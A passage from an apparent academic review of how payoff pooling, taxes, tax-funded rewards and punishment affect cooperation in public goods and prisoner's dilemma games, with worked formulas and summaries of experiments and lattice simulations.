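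Punishing low contributors can enforce contributions that harm the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), groups of four played a game in which each contributed token returned only 0.2 to each member, so the group lost a fifth of everything it contributed. Participants still contributed 3.4 tokens per round on average when they could punish, compared with 0.7 when they could not. Punishers mainly targeted low contributors, who lost 1.20 units per round, while high contributors lost 0.35.

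In a second experiment, more than half of the participants judged it very inappropriate to contribute nothing, although that was the best choice for the group. Abbink and colleagues conclude that punishment enforced a norm whether or not the norm did any good. They cannot rule out that some people hold a personal moral belief that everyone should contribute.

Equal-split pooling avoids both problems because it cannot single out contributors and never makes a harmful contribution profitable. In Abbink and colleagues' game, the smallest effective pooled share would be 3.2/3, which is more than 1, so no possible share would be effective. Pooling can still take money from a contributor who started with more tokens than the others.

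### Paying the punishers

Paying peer punishers might reduce second-order free riding, since they bear a cost for the group. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, tested such payments with American participants in a game other than the public goods game. One player received $20 and either kept it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whether or not the first had shared. In some conditions, the third player received a bonus for taking the money.

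In the first experiment, 950 people each decided once whether to keep or split the money. The average amounts that receivers could expect imply that 58% shared without a punisher, 59% with an unpaid punisher and 49% with a paid one. The drop with a paid punisher occurred before anyone had experienced punishment.

The second experiment lasted 12 rounds and recorded what the punishers did:

| Share of decisions punished | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
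|---|---|---|
| First player kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| First player shared | 8% | 23% |

Payment increased the difference between the two rates from 43 to 49 percentage points, so the financial incentive to share was slightly stronger with paid punishers, but sharing still fell. Alam and Rai argue that when punishers are paid, people can no longer tell whether a punisher disapproves of selfishness or wants the bonus, and they become unsure whether sharing will protect them.

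Two further experiments support this account. In one, a computer always punished people who kept the money and never punished those who shared. Participants who believed that the punisher was paid still shared less than those who believed the punisher was unpaid, and the gap did not close over eight rounds. In the other, the rules allowed punishers to fine only those who kept everything, and the difference between paid and unpaid punishers disappeared.

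Receivers did not foresee that a paid punisher could lower their earnings. Of the 399 who could choose their conditions, 42.5% chose a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid punisher with the larger fine could expect $4.73, almost 20% less than without any punisher.

Alam and Rai point out that their main game involves dividing money rather than contributing to a common pot, but they replicated the first result in a public goods game. They also cite studies suggesting that trust matters, including Balliet and Van Lange's (2013) meta-analysis covering 18 societies. Punishment and cooperation are only weakly related in societies with little trust. A fixed rule such as pooling has no punisher whose motives people might doubt, though they may still distrust the authority that collects the money.

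### Pooling and punishment together

Hintze and colleagues also worked out what happens when a group pools payoffs and its members punish each other. In their model, fines and the cost of imposing them come off the players' payoffs before the group pools a share of them. Let s be the selfishness (the share that players keep), F the total fine that a free rider expects, and G the total that the others expect to spend on punishing that free rider. Their condition for contributing to pay can then be written as:

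r > s × n × (1 − F) + (1 − s) × (1 − F − G)

For a group of five with s = 0.5, F = 0.2 and G = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 2.35. The next table compares this with the other combinations:

| Scheme | Contributing pays if r is above |
|---|---|
| Neither pooling nor punishment | 5 |
| Punishment only | 4 |
| Pooling half of all payoffs | 3 |
| Both | 2.35 |

G lowers the threshold because sharing makes the free rider bear part of the group's loss from spending on punishment. Suppose that a free rider switches to contributing, so the others no longer have to spend 0.1 on punishing this player. Without pooling, they keep the whole saving. If the group pools half of its payoffs, half of the saving goes into the pool and the player who switched receives a fifth of that, or 0.01, which slightly increases the incentive to contribute.

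The fine accounts for 0.6 of the threshold's drop from 3 to 2.35, and the cost of punishing accounts for only 0.05. In simulations by Hintze and colleagues, changing the fine also shifts the threshold much more than changing the cost.

In this example, the effects of punishment and pooling partly overlap, although Hintze and colleagues describe the combination as synergistic. Punishment alone lowers the threshold by 1 and pooling alone by 2, but together they lower it by 2.65 rather than 3. Pooling weakens the fine because a fined free rider also pays less into the pool. With half of all payoffs pooled, a fine of 0.2 leaves the free rider only 0.12 worse off.

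The formula also takes the number of punishers as given. Pooling makes punishing somewhat more attractive relative to leaving it to others. If a punisher spends one token, a contributor in the same group who did not punish ends up half a token ahead instead of one. But every fine now shrinks the pool, so punishing reduces the earnings of the punisher and all other contributors even if imposing a fine is free. Hintze and colleagues compare this to a society that spends more on police and prisons and has less to share out.

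In their simulations with punishment, punishing died out where free riding won. Where everyone contributed, nobody was left to punish, so the inherited probability of punishing drifted and the threat survived only by chance, as in the model with three types of player.

### A tax before the punishment stage

If people punish free riders because they dislike unequal earnings, a tax that evens out earnings should reduce punishment. Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono (2026), in *Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment*, tested this with 320 people in 80 groups of four at a laboratory in Nice. Each group played one public goods game with r = 1.5. Everyone started with 240 units in half of the groups, while the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520 in the other half.

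After the game, half the groups of each kind learned that a proportional tax would apply, with the proceeds shared equally. Everyone then received another 60 units and could spend them on punishment. Each unit spent took three from the target.

Redistribution did not significantly reduce the total amount of punishment, whether or not participants started with equal amounts. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire measure of inequality aversion did not punish free riders more. The experiment was large enough to detect small to medium effects, so it may have missed a smaller one.

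An analysis that Andersson and colleagues had not planned in advance found that the tax changed who received the punishment. When starting amounts were unequal and there was no tax, people spent about 3.1 more units punishing a free rider for every 100 units the free rider had earned. With the tax, the figure was 0.7, which is not reliably different from zero. People seem to punish free riders in general for not contributing and rich free riders partly for being rich, and redistribution addresses only the second motive.

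The experiment does not test whether redistribution increases contributions, because participants learned about the tax only after they had contributed. Even if they had known, the tax would have had to exceed 83% to make contributing profitable in a group of four with r = 1.5.

The size of the tax is also unclear. The paper gives a rate of 1.3, which would reverse the ranking of incomes. If nobody contributed and the four players had 43, 146, 251 and 520 units, the tax would leave the poorest with 299 and the richest with 156. Andersson and colleagues write that the tax "partially addressed" inequality, which fits a rate below 1. The printed figure is therefore probably a misprint, and it is uncertain how strong the tax was in the evidence on how people punish after redistribution.

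No study yet seems to have directly compared pooling, punishment and reward under equal conditions. Sefton and colleagues held the game constant but did not test an automatic tax, and Hintze and colleagues left out rewards. A fair experiment would keep the group size and r the same, announce each scheme before people contribute, and make all three incentives change the return on contributing by the same amount. It would also have to run for more than ten rounds, because punishment looks worst in the early rounds and reward in the late ones.

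## Taxes that pay for bonuses or fines

Equal-split pooling gives most of the money back to the people who paid it. A group could instead tax payoffs at a lower rate and give the whole pool to the contributors.

The hardest player to persuade is one whose groupmates all contribute, because the pool then has the most recipients. If this player contributes too, everyone gets their tax back and ends with r tokens. If the player keeps the token, they earn 1 + r − r/n, pay tax on it and receive nothing from the pool. Contributing therefore pays, whatever the others do, if the tax rate is above:

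(1 − r/n) / (1 + r − r/n)

With five players and r = 3, the required tax is 12%, compared with 50% under equal-split pooling. If four players contribute and one free rides, both schemes at these rates leave each contributor with 2.5 and the free rider with 3.0. The difference in tax rates is larger in big groups. With 100 players and r = 3, the required tax is about 24%, compared with 98% under equal-split pooling.

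Everyone pays the tax, so second-order free riding does not arise. But someone now has to tell contributors from free riders.

### Bonuses and fines from the same tax

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The paradigm of tax-reward and tax-punishment strategies*, compare two ways of spending a tax. Each of n players pays a flat amount δ. The proceeds either go to the contributors in equal shares or pay for fines that the free riders bear in equal shares, with one token of tax paying for one token of fines. If groups form at random and a fraction x of the population contributes, the scheme improves the average payoff of contributors relative to free riders by:

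- δ × [1 − (1 − x)ⁿ] / x if the tax pays for bonuses
- δ × (1 − xⁿ) / (1 − x) if the tax pays for fines

For groups of five, these formulas give the following incentives, as multiples of the tax:

| Share of contributors | Bonuses | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Close to 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

When the group's tax pays for bonuses, a lone contributor collects all of it, so bonuses are strongest when contributors are rare. When the tax pays for fines, all of it goes toward fining a lone free rider, so fines are strongest when free riders are rare.

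In the public goods game with r = 3, the incentive has to exceed 0.4 tokens. If each player pays a tax of 0.2, the incentive must therefore be more than twice the tax. With bonuses, contributors spread from any positive starting share but stop at about 48% of the population. With fines, they take over the population if they start above about 52%, and otherwise die out. Both schemes work from any starting share if the tax is above 0.4, and neither works if it is below 0.08. A government that paid bonuses until half of the population contributed and then switched to fines could reach full contribution with a tax of about 0.21.

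Once everyone contributes, each player gets their tax back as a bonus, so the bonuses have no net cost. Under the fine, players would keep paying 0.2 tokens each even with nobody left to fine, unless the authority stopped collecting the tax.

Wang and colleagues apply the formulas to 1,000 people who share a renewable resource, such as a pasture. Some keep to a quota, and the others take 50% more. In one example, a person who exceeds the quota while everyone else complies gains an extra 0.042 units. Bonuses can keep everyone compliant only if the tax exceeds 0.042 per person. Fines need a tax of only 0.00004 per person, because the tax from all 1,000 people is used to fine the one offender.

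However, fines make the outcome less predictable. With bonuses, the population always settled into the same long-run state from any starting point, but with fines it sometimes had two possible long-run states, and in some cases compliance and the resource rose and fell indefinitely. If the resource grew back too slowly, neither scheme could save it, because the quota was too high.

*Evolutionary dynamics of tax-based strong altruistic reward and punishment* (Yang and Yang, 2024) reports that tax-funded rewards led to more cooperation than tax-funded punishment in a public goods game. The formulas above suggest that such a ranking depends on the size of the tax and how many people contribute at the start.

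### The bonus a government has to pay

These models assume that the authority always knows who contributed. Schweitzer, Verginer and Vaccario (2021), in *Should the government reward cooperation?*, drop that assumption. Their agents play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Each agent plays m games per period. A government taxes everyone's income at the same rate and pays a bonus to each agent it classifies as a cooperator. It classifies each agent correctly with probability q.

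If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x per game on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, so defecting earns 1 + x more. The tax takes the same fraction of both incomes, so it doesn't change which choice earns more.

If the bonus is b, a cooperator receives it with probability q and a defector receives it by mistake with probability 1 − q. Cooperating therefore raises the expected bonus by (2q − 1)b. To make cooperating at least as attractive as defecting, the bonus has to reach:

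m(1 + x) / (2q − 1)

| Share of cooperators | Bonus per game, accuracy 1 | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.88 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

When accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75, the bonus has to double to give the same incentive. Cooperators then miss the bonus a quarter of the time and defectors receive it a quarter of the time, so cooperating raises a player's expected bonus by only half the full amount. At an accuracy of 0.5, no bonus is large enough, because cooperators and defectors are equally likely to receive one. The scheme is then on average the same as global pooling.

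### Why cooperation stalls

Mistakes also make the scheme more expensive, because the government pays larger bonuses and some of them go to defectors. Schweitzer and colleagues work out how much cooperation a given tax rate can pay for if running the scheme costs nothing. The next table follows from their formulas:

| Tax rate | Highest share of cooperators, accuracy 1 | Accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
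| 25% | 50% | none |
| 30% | 66% | none |
| 40% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

(For a tax of 30% and perfect accuracy, the paper prints 64%, but its formula gives 66%.)

With a 25% tax, the share of cooperators stops rising at one half because the total bonuses needed grow much faster than the tax revenue. As the share rises from 50% to 100%, twice as many agents qualify for a bonus, and each bonus has to be a third larger because defecting is more tempting among cooperators. Average income from the games rises only from 2.25 to 3 per game. The simulations by Schweitzer and colleagues closely matched the predicted limits.

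A government that cares about its own budget might stop even earlier. With a 40% tax and perfect accuracy, the surplus left after paying bonuses is largest when only 30% of the population cooperates, and it falls to zero at full cooperation.

### When agents compare the two camps

So far, each agent has compared the income it could expect from cooperating with what it could expect from defecting, which Schweitzer and colleagues call the local scenario. In their global scenario, agents compare how much cooperators and defectors earn as groups. The labels refer only to the information agents use, not to local and global pooling, because one government taxes the whole population in both scenarios.

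The model's formula for the global scenario compares the total gains of the two camps, not the gains per member. Cooperators earn 3x each and make up a fraction x of the population, so without a bonus their total is 3x² per game. The defectors' total is (1 − x)(1 + 4x). With perfect accuracy, the cooperators' total is larger if the bonus per game is above 1/x + 3 − 7x. The table compares this with the bonus that agents need when they compare their own options:

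| Share of cooperators | Own options, accuracy 1 | Camp totals, accuracy 1 | Camp totals, accuracy 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 12.3 | no bonus is enough |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 25.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.65 | 0 | 0 |

The required bonus now falls as cooperation spreads and disappears once about 65% of the population cooperates. Cooperation then keeps spreading without a bonus, and the government can lower the tax. The difficulty is getting started, because a tax of 25% works only if at least half of the population already cooperates, and a tax of 40% only if about 32% does. With perfect accuracy, a tax of 50% is enough for almost any starting share. With an accuracy of 0.75, no tax is high enough unless more than a quarter of the population already cooperates, because defectors would otherwise receive more bonuses in total than cooperators.

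The low bonuses depend on agents comparing the total earnings of the two groups. If 70% of agents cooperate and there is no bonus, each cooperator earns 2.1 per game and each defector earns 3.8. But for every 100 agents, the 70 cooperators earn 147 in total and the 30 defectors earn 114, so agents switch to cooperating even though each cooperator earns less. If agents compared average earnings, the gap would again be 1 + x and cooperation would stall as before.

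Schweitzer and colleagues argue that people may find it easier to see which group is wealthier than to calculate their own payoff. That is plausible, but people who can see a group's wealth can often also see how its members live. In the model, cooperation can sustain itself if people follow the larger camp. This is much weaker evidence that a real government could stop paying bonuses.

### The cost of knowing who contributed

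Identifying cooperators accurately also costs money. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that, in the global scenario, a government could spend heavily on this at first and less once cooperation is common. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, study a compulsory tax that funds an institution to monitor people's behaviour and announce who has a good reputation, so that everyone agrees on who deserves help. They also ask how a population can keep such an institution effective and honest. Mistakes can be deliberate, as in the tax model of Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective*, where officials can take bribes to overlook free riders.

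### Paying the punishers

A tax can also pay players to punish others. In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) simulate this on a square lattice with overlapping groups of five. Players contribute or free ride, and either kind may also punish. Every group member pays a tax T, which the group's punishers share. Each punisher pays a fixed cost G, even if there is nobody to punish, and fines every other member who free rides.

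In a group with k punishers, each gains 5T/k from the tax and pays G. If T is larger than G, punishing is profitable even when all five members do it. In the simulations, punishing contributors could then take over the whole lattice at almost any value of r. If T is smaller than G, punishers are worse off than contributors who do not punish, except when the group has few punishers. With G = 1 and T = 0.3, a lone punisher gains 0.5, but two punishers lose 0.25 each. With T = 0.2, even a lone punisher only breaks even.

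Lee and colleagues simulated 14,641 combinations of the multiplier, tax, fine and punishment cost, and found many different outcomes. In one series, G was 1, T was 0.3 and r was 3.6, too low for contributors to survive without help. With very small fines, free riders and punishing free riders coexisted on the lattice. Larger fines left only ordinary free riders, because the punishing free riders fined each other. When the fine reached 0.27, contributors and punishing contributors suddenly appeared alongside the free riders. Still larger fines eliminated the free riders.

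An earlier version of the model used a well-mixed population and had only two outcomes. Free riders and punishing free riders coexisted at low values of r, and contributors and punishing contributors coexisted at high values.

### How strategies chase one another

Where contributors, punishing contributors and free riders coexist, none of the three can hold its position, because each loses to another. This is called cyclic dominance and works like rock-paper-scissors. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with r = 3.2, a fine of 0.9, a punishment cost of 1 and a tax of 0.2. With these values, their payoff formulas give the following results:

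- A free rider in the middle of a block of contributors earns 3.1 tokens more than each neighbour, so free riding spreads among contributors.
- A contributor in the middle of a block of punishing contributors earns 3.9 more than each neighbour, mainly by avoiding the cost of punishment, so punishing dies out.
- A free rider in the middle of a block of punishing contributors pays 18 tokens in fines and ends 11 behind each neighbour. Along a straight front between the two types, the punishing contributors lead by 5.3, so they advance into areas of free riders.

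The three strategies form bands that rotate in spirals across the lattice. At any one place, free riders replace contributors who do not punish, contributors who punish replace the free riders, and contributors who do not punish then replace those who do.

Under cyclic dominance, a policy change that helps one strategy can end up helping the strategy that beats it. With the same fine, cost and tax, contributors survived at high values of r, disappeared as r fell, and came back together with punishing contributors when r fell further. A lower r strengthens free riders against contributors, but this mostly benefits the punishing contributors, who spread by displacing free riders.

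A cycle also needs a large enough grid to last. In a related model, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021, *Mercenary punishment in structured populations*) found that the shares of contributors, free riders and punishers swing widely on small grids, so one of the three strategies can die out by chance. If contributors disappear first, punishers can eliminate the free riders and take over, even where free riders would have won or all three strategies would have survived on a large grid.

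The punishers in that model act as a tax-funded police force and do not contribute to the public good. With r = 3 and no tax, punishers took over when the cost of punishing was low and the fine was high, which left nobody to produce the public good. A higher punishment cost allowed contributors to survive alongside them, and the average payoff was highest at an intermediate cost. When punishers received a tax of 0.2 per player and group, they took over in most of the combinations of cost and fine that Lee and colleagues tested. With this tax and small fines, only punishers and free riders remained. A tax that makes punishing attractive enough can therefore drive out contributors.

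### Light fines for many or heavy fines for few

A government with a limited budget may have to choose between fining many free riders lightly and fining a few heavily. *Punishment Based on Public Benefit Fund Significantly Promotes Cooperation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2014) studies this choice in a prisoner's dilemma on a 100-by-100 lattice. The quarter of players with the highest payoffs pay a 10% tax, the next quarter pay 5%, and the rest pay nothing. The fine is a fraction s of what a defector earns from a cooperator, and it falls on a fraction 1 − s of the defectors, so a 20% fine reaches 80% of them.

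Intermediate values of s worked best, with nearly full cooperation at s = 0.5. This is expected, because the average fine is proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5. But light fines for many players led to more cooperation than heavy fines for few, even though the average fine is the same at s = 0.2 and s = 0.8.

The imitation rule probably explains this. Once a fine has put a defector clearly behind a neighbour, a larger fine barely reduces the chance that the neighbour copies the defector, while defectors who escape a fine are still likely to be copied. Suppose a defector earns 1.5 from each cooperator and is 0.2 ahead of a neighbour. At the simulations' selection strength of 10, the neighbour copies this defector with an average probability of 0.39 under the light scheme and 0.70 under the heavy one. The heavy scheme would do better against a defector with a much larger lead,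 because a light fine would not close the gap.

The size of the fines does not depend on how much the tax raises, so the model does not test whether the tax raises enough to pay for them. The results also depend on the network. When some links connected distant players, cooperation nearly died out at high levels of temptation, whatever the fine.

### Transfers based on reputation

In *Promoting cooperation by reputation-based payoff transfer mechanism in public goods game* (2020), players on a lattice earn reputation scores, and those with low scores give part of their payoffs to those with high scores, so the scheme needs no outside money. Cooperation rose only slightly under some transfer rules but became nearly universal under the best one, even with a small multiplier. Larger transfers usually led to more cooperation.

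The appraisal model mentioned earlier divides part of the pot according to performance. Each of a player's four neighbours gives them a score. A contributor's score is the proportion of contributors in the neighbour's group, and a free rider's score is minus the proportion of free riders there. Within each group, the member with the lowest average score gets nothing from the performance part, and the others share it in proportion to how far their average scores are above the lowest.

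Suppose a group has four contributors with equal scores and one free rider, r is 3, and 40% of the pot depends on performance. Each contributor receives 2.64 tokens from the pot of 12, and the free rider receives 1.44. The free rider also kept one token, so it ends with 2.44, which is 0.20 less than each contributor. If the pot were divided equally, the free rider would end one token ahead.

In the simulations in *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, contributors needed r to be above about 3.4 if the whole pot was divided equally, but only above about 2.0 if 40% depended on performance. Part of this effect comes from a second rule, which makes players more likely to copy neighbours with a good reputation. Without this rule, r had to exceed 2.7 even when half of the pot depended on performance. At r = 3, contributors survived when 25% of the pot depended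 on performance and died out when only 5% did.

The scores always distinguish the two types, because contributors score above zero and free riders below it. The model therefore assumes perfect accuracy, and the paper leaves scoring errors to later work. But a score also depends on the neighbours' groups, so a contributor next to free riders scores lower than one in the middle of a cluster of contributors. In a group where all five members contribute but their scores differ, the lowest scorer still gets no performance pay.

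*Cooperative evolution with reward-based heterogeneous tax in spatial public goods games* models a tax that funds rewards for contributors, where both the tax and its distribution can differ between players. Changing the cost of giving rewards had little effect on the number of free riders and mainly shifted the balance between the different kinds of contributors.

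## Evasion, running costs and unequal players

Most models of payoff redistribution assume that everyone pays the tax, that the whole pool goes back to the players, and that all players start with the same number of tokens. Redistribution works differently, and usually worse, when any of these assumptions fails.

### Staying out of the pool

Suppose five players pool half of their payoffs and r is 3. If all of them contribute their token, each ends with 3. If one player instead leaves the redistribution pool and keeps the token, that player still receives a share of the pot. Everyone gets 2.4 from the pot, so the outsider ends with 3.4 and the other four with 2.4 each.

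The departure also weakens the incentive for those who stay. In a pool with m members, the return on contributing is:

r/n − (1 − p) − p/m

A member's net gain from contributing a token is zero in a pool of five. In a pool of four it is −0.025, because a player who keeps a token gets back a quarter of the tax on it instead of a fifth. It falls to −0.07 with three members and −0.15 with two. If the members respond by keeping their tokens, everyone ends with 1, including the player who left.

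With a larger pooled share, the pool can lose some members before this happens. The table shows the smallest pool in which contributing still pays, and what the players earn if only its members contribute:

| Pooled share | Smallest pool that works | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.53 | 5 | 3.0 | |
| 0.53 to 0.60 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
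| Above 0.80 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Some players therefore have a selfish reason to join. If the pooled share is 0.52 and everyone can see who is in the pool before contributing, any of the five who left would end all contributions and finish with 1 instead of 3. At a pooled share of 0.7, the first and second players to leave each gain 0.4 because the others keep contributing, but contributions end if any of the remaining three leaves. A higher pooled share strengthens the incentive to contribute but also makes it safer to leave the pool, so the group can end up with fewer contributors.

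Falkinger's rule gives players even less reason to stay. Its rate β doesn't depend on the number of members, so a pool of two still works if β is above 0.4, and self-interested players would leave until only two remained.

*Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* defends the tax with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", arguing that people who did not yet know their own position would choose a society with redistribution if average payoffs were higher there. Players in its model cannot opt out. The argument is a good one for making the tax compulsory, but it gives people no reason to stay if they already know that the others will stay.

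### Groups that decide for themselves

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people set up an institution that outsiders can exploit. Their institution was an organisation rather than a pool, and it made its members contribute everything, but they note that the same problem of joining arises under Falkinger's rule.

Students in Amsterdam played in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, and each student received 20 points per round. Players first said whether they wanted to join the organisation. Those who did then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them agreed. Its members shared a cost of 2 points.

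In one condition, each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every player. Two members would earn only 15 points each, less than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. Three members would earn 23.3 each while the outsider earned 44. In the other condition each point returned 0.65, and two members were enough. Self-interested players should form organisations of exactly these sizes, but most groups did not:

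| | Each point returns 0.4 | Each point returns 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worthwhile organisation | 3 members | 2 members |
| Attempts that led to an organisation | 43% | 61% |
| Organisations that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Average contribution if groups could organise | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution if they could not | 5.0 | 12.4 |

When three players wanted to join in the first condition, they formed the organisation only 23% of the time, although each would have earned more by doing so. When all four wanted to join, they formed it 69% of the time, and 94% in the last five rounds. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal earnings. This dislike means that nobody can count on the others to proceed without them, so every player is decisive. But it also led many groups to reject an organisation that would have helped them. In the second condition,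 groups that failed to organise contributed 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though this difference is only marginally significant.

The gain in average contributions was clear in the first condition but not statistically significant in the second. The unanimous vote also matters, because an existing pool does not usually dissolve when one member leaves. Members had to contribute, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have cheated.

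### Hiding earnings and bribing officials

Players can also stay in the pool and hide part of what they earn. Equal-split pooling works only through its tax on kept tokens, and these are the easiest part of a payoff to hide. If players can conceal a fraction h of the tokens they keep, the return on contributing is:

r/n − 1 + p(1 − h)(n − 1)/n

In the five-player example, hiding a fifth of all kept tokens raises the required pooled share from 0.5 to 0.625. If players can hide half, contributing is no more profitable than keeping tokens, even with complete pooling.

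Li and colleagues model both tax evasion and the officials who are supposed to prevent it. Citizens occupy one 50-by-50 lattice and officials another. Each citizen belongs to five groups and either pays a tax of 1 into each group's pot or evades. Each official oversees one group. Fair officials fine every evader between 1 and 2 tokens. Corrupt officials instead take a bribe, which costs the evader a fixed fraction of the fine. All officials earn a small fee for every taxpayer in their group, and corrupt officials also pay to avoid discovery. Citizens copy neighbours who earn more, and so do officials.

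Under a fair official, evaders always end up worse off than if they had paid the tax, because the fine is larger. Under a corrupt official, they often end up better off. In the main simulations, a corrupt official gains enough from a single evader to cover the cost of concealment, but loses by being corrupt if the whole group pays the tax. Compliance and honest supervision therefore support each other, as do evasion and corruption. Taxpayers survived in clusters in the simulations, supervised by smaller clusters of fair officials.

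The table shows the r that taxpayers needed when the bribe was 30% of the fine. Its last column is 3.5 times what an evader saves in each group after paying the bribe:

| Fine | Bribe | r needed in the simulations | 3.5 × (1 − bribe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 1.6 | 0.48 | 1.75 | 1.82 |

If every official is corrupt, citizens are in effect playing the ordinary lattice game with a smaller cost of contributing, so the r they need falls in proportion to that cost. The close match suggests that taxpayers first establish themselves under corrupt officials, and that a higher fine helps them at that point mainly by raising the bribe.

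With a fine of 1.2, compliance was hardest to achieve at an intermediate bribe, 45% of the fine. Officials gain little from corruption when the bribe is below 6% of the fine, and above 75% a bribe costs the evader at least 0.9, almost as much as the tax. Quadrupling the officials' fee helped only slightly, lowering the required r from 2.30 to 2.18.

One result does not fit the calculation above. With a fine of 1.2, a bribe of 0.48 and no cost of concealment, every official became corrupt, and Li and colleagues report that taxpayers needed r above 2.65, while the calculation gives about 1.8. In another of their series with the same fine and bribe, where all officials were also corrupt, about half of the citizens complied at r = 2.

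### When evaders shrink the enforcement budget

Citizens pay nothing for supervision in that model, because the officials' fees do not come out of the pot. In *Analytical modelling of compliance dynamics under fiscal feedback* (Meacci, Muñoz and Nuño, 2026), the authorities instead spend a fixed share of tax revenue on catching evaders, so more evasion leaves less money for enforcement.

People in the model copy those who do better, and some evaders give up of their own accord. Detection turns an evader back into a payer and may also bring a fine. Leaving out spending on education, which the full model includes, the number of evaders grows at this rate per evader:

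λc(1 − FDc) − μ − Dc

Here c is the share of people who pay, λ the speed of imitation, μ the rate at which evaders give up, D the yearly detection rate when everyone pays, and F the fine, measured in years of tax.

Without a fine, the expression is (λ − D)c − μ. If compliance falls, the authorities catch fewer evaders, but evaders also meet fewer payers who might copy them. Both effects are proportional to c, so there is no tipping point. With a fine, falling compliance weakens the deterrent faster than it slows the spread of evasion, so a society can get stuck at low compliance.

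Take a fine of ten years' tax and an enforcement budget of 5% of the common wealth. With the paper's reference values, everyone ends up paying if more than about 85% pay at the start. If fewer do, compliance settles at about 25%. The same values give the budgets needed to keep everyone paying and to restore compliance after a collapse:

| Fine, in years of tax | Budget to keep full compliance | Budget to restore it |
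|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 3.1% | 4.4% |

Larger fines reduce the budget needed both to maintain compliance and to restore it after a collapse, but they widen the gap between the two budgets. If the fine were 20 years' tax, a government that had cut its budget to the minimum for a compliant population would have to raise it by about two fifths to recover from a collapse. Meacci and colleagues also find that recovery takes very long when the budget is barely large enough. They did not model payoff pooling, but a pool that paid its auditors out of its own revenue might also need a larger budget to recover from a collapse than to prevent one.

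### Running costs

Even if nobody evades, collecting the money and paying it out again costs something. Suppose that running the scheme uses up a share s of the pool. Each player ends with:

(1 − p) × own payoff + p(1 − s)/n × (sum of the group's payoffs)

The return on contributing becomes:

(1 − p)(r/n − 1) + p(1 − s)(r − 1)/n

This is positive if:

r > [n(1 − p) + p(1 − s)] / (1 − ps)

With no running cost, this is the ordinary threshold. The next table shows how it rises with the running cost in a group of five. Its last two columns keep r at 3 and show the pooled share the group would need and what each player would earn if all contributed at that share:

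| Share of the pool lost | Critical r if p = 0.5 | Pooled share needed if r = 3 | Each player's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 0.53 | 2.84 |
| 0.2 | 3.22 | 0.56 | 2.67 |
| 0.3 | 3.35 | 0.59 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

Losses from the pool reduce payoffs more than they weaken the incentive to contribute. When the pool loses a fifth of its money and p is 0.5, the critical r rises by only 0.22, but a tenth of all payoffs is lost even if everyone contributes.

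With a less productive pot, the scheme can achieve full cooperation and still leave everyone poorer. If r is 1.2 and the pool loses a fifth, the group has to pool 96% of its payoffs to get everyone to contribute. Each player then ends with 0.97 tokens, less than the 1 token they would keep with no scheme and no contributions.

Running costs also make pooling and Falkinger's rule no longer equivalent. With four contributors and one free rider, the pool collects 6.5 tokens to move 0.4, so losing a fifth of what is collected destroys 1.3 tokens. Falkinger's rule collects only the 0.4 from the free rider and would lose 0.08. If everyone contributes, Falkinger's rule collects nothing. An organiser who can observe contributions should therefore base the tax on them, or at least collect and pay out only the net amounts, unless observing contributions costs more than the pool would lose.

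People do not seem to avoid wasteful redistribution when they benefit from it. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* (Czarnik, 2006) used the same payoff formula in an experiment with 72 students in Kraków who had earned 15, 30 or 60 zloty by decoding a text. Students with unequal earnings played in pairs, and each proposed a tax rate. The average of the two rates applied, and running the tax used up 10% or 30% of the revenue. The students could then give each other money with no loss.

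If a student with 30 zloty and one with 15 paid a 50% tax and lost 30% of the revenue, the richer student would lose 7.13 zloty and the poorer would gain only 0.38. Both would do better if the poorer student proposed no tax and the richer gave, say, 3 zloty. But whatever the other does, the poorer student gains by proposing a tax and the richer by giving nothing. In the first games, the poorer students in these pairs proposed a tax of 41% on average, and those who had 15 zloty when their partner had 60 proposed 75%. The richer students proposed between 1% and 5%.

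### Taxes and voluntary giving

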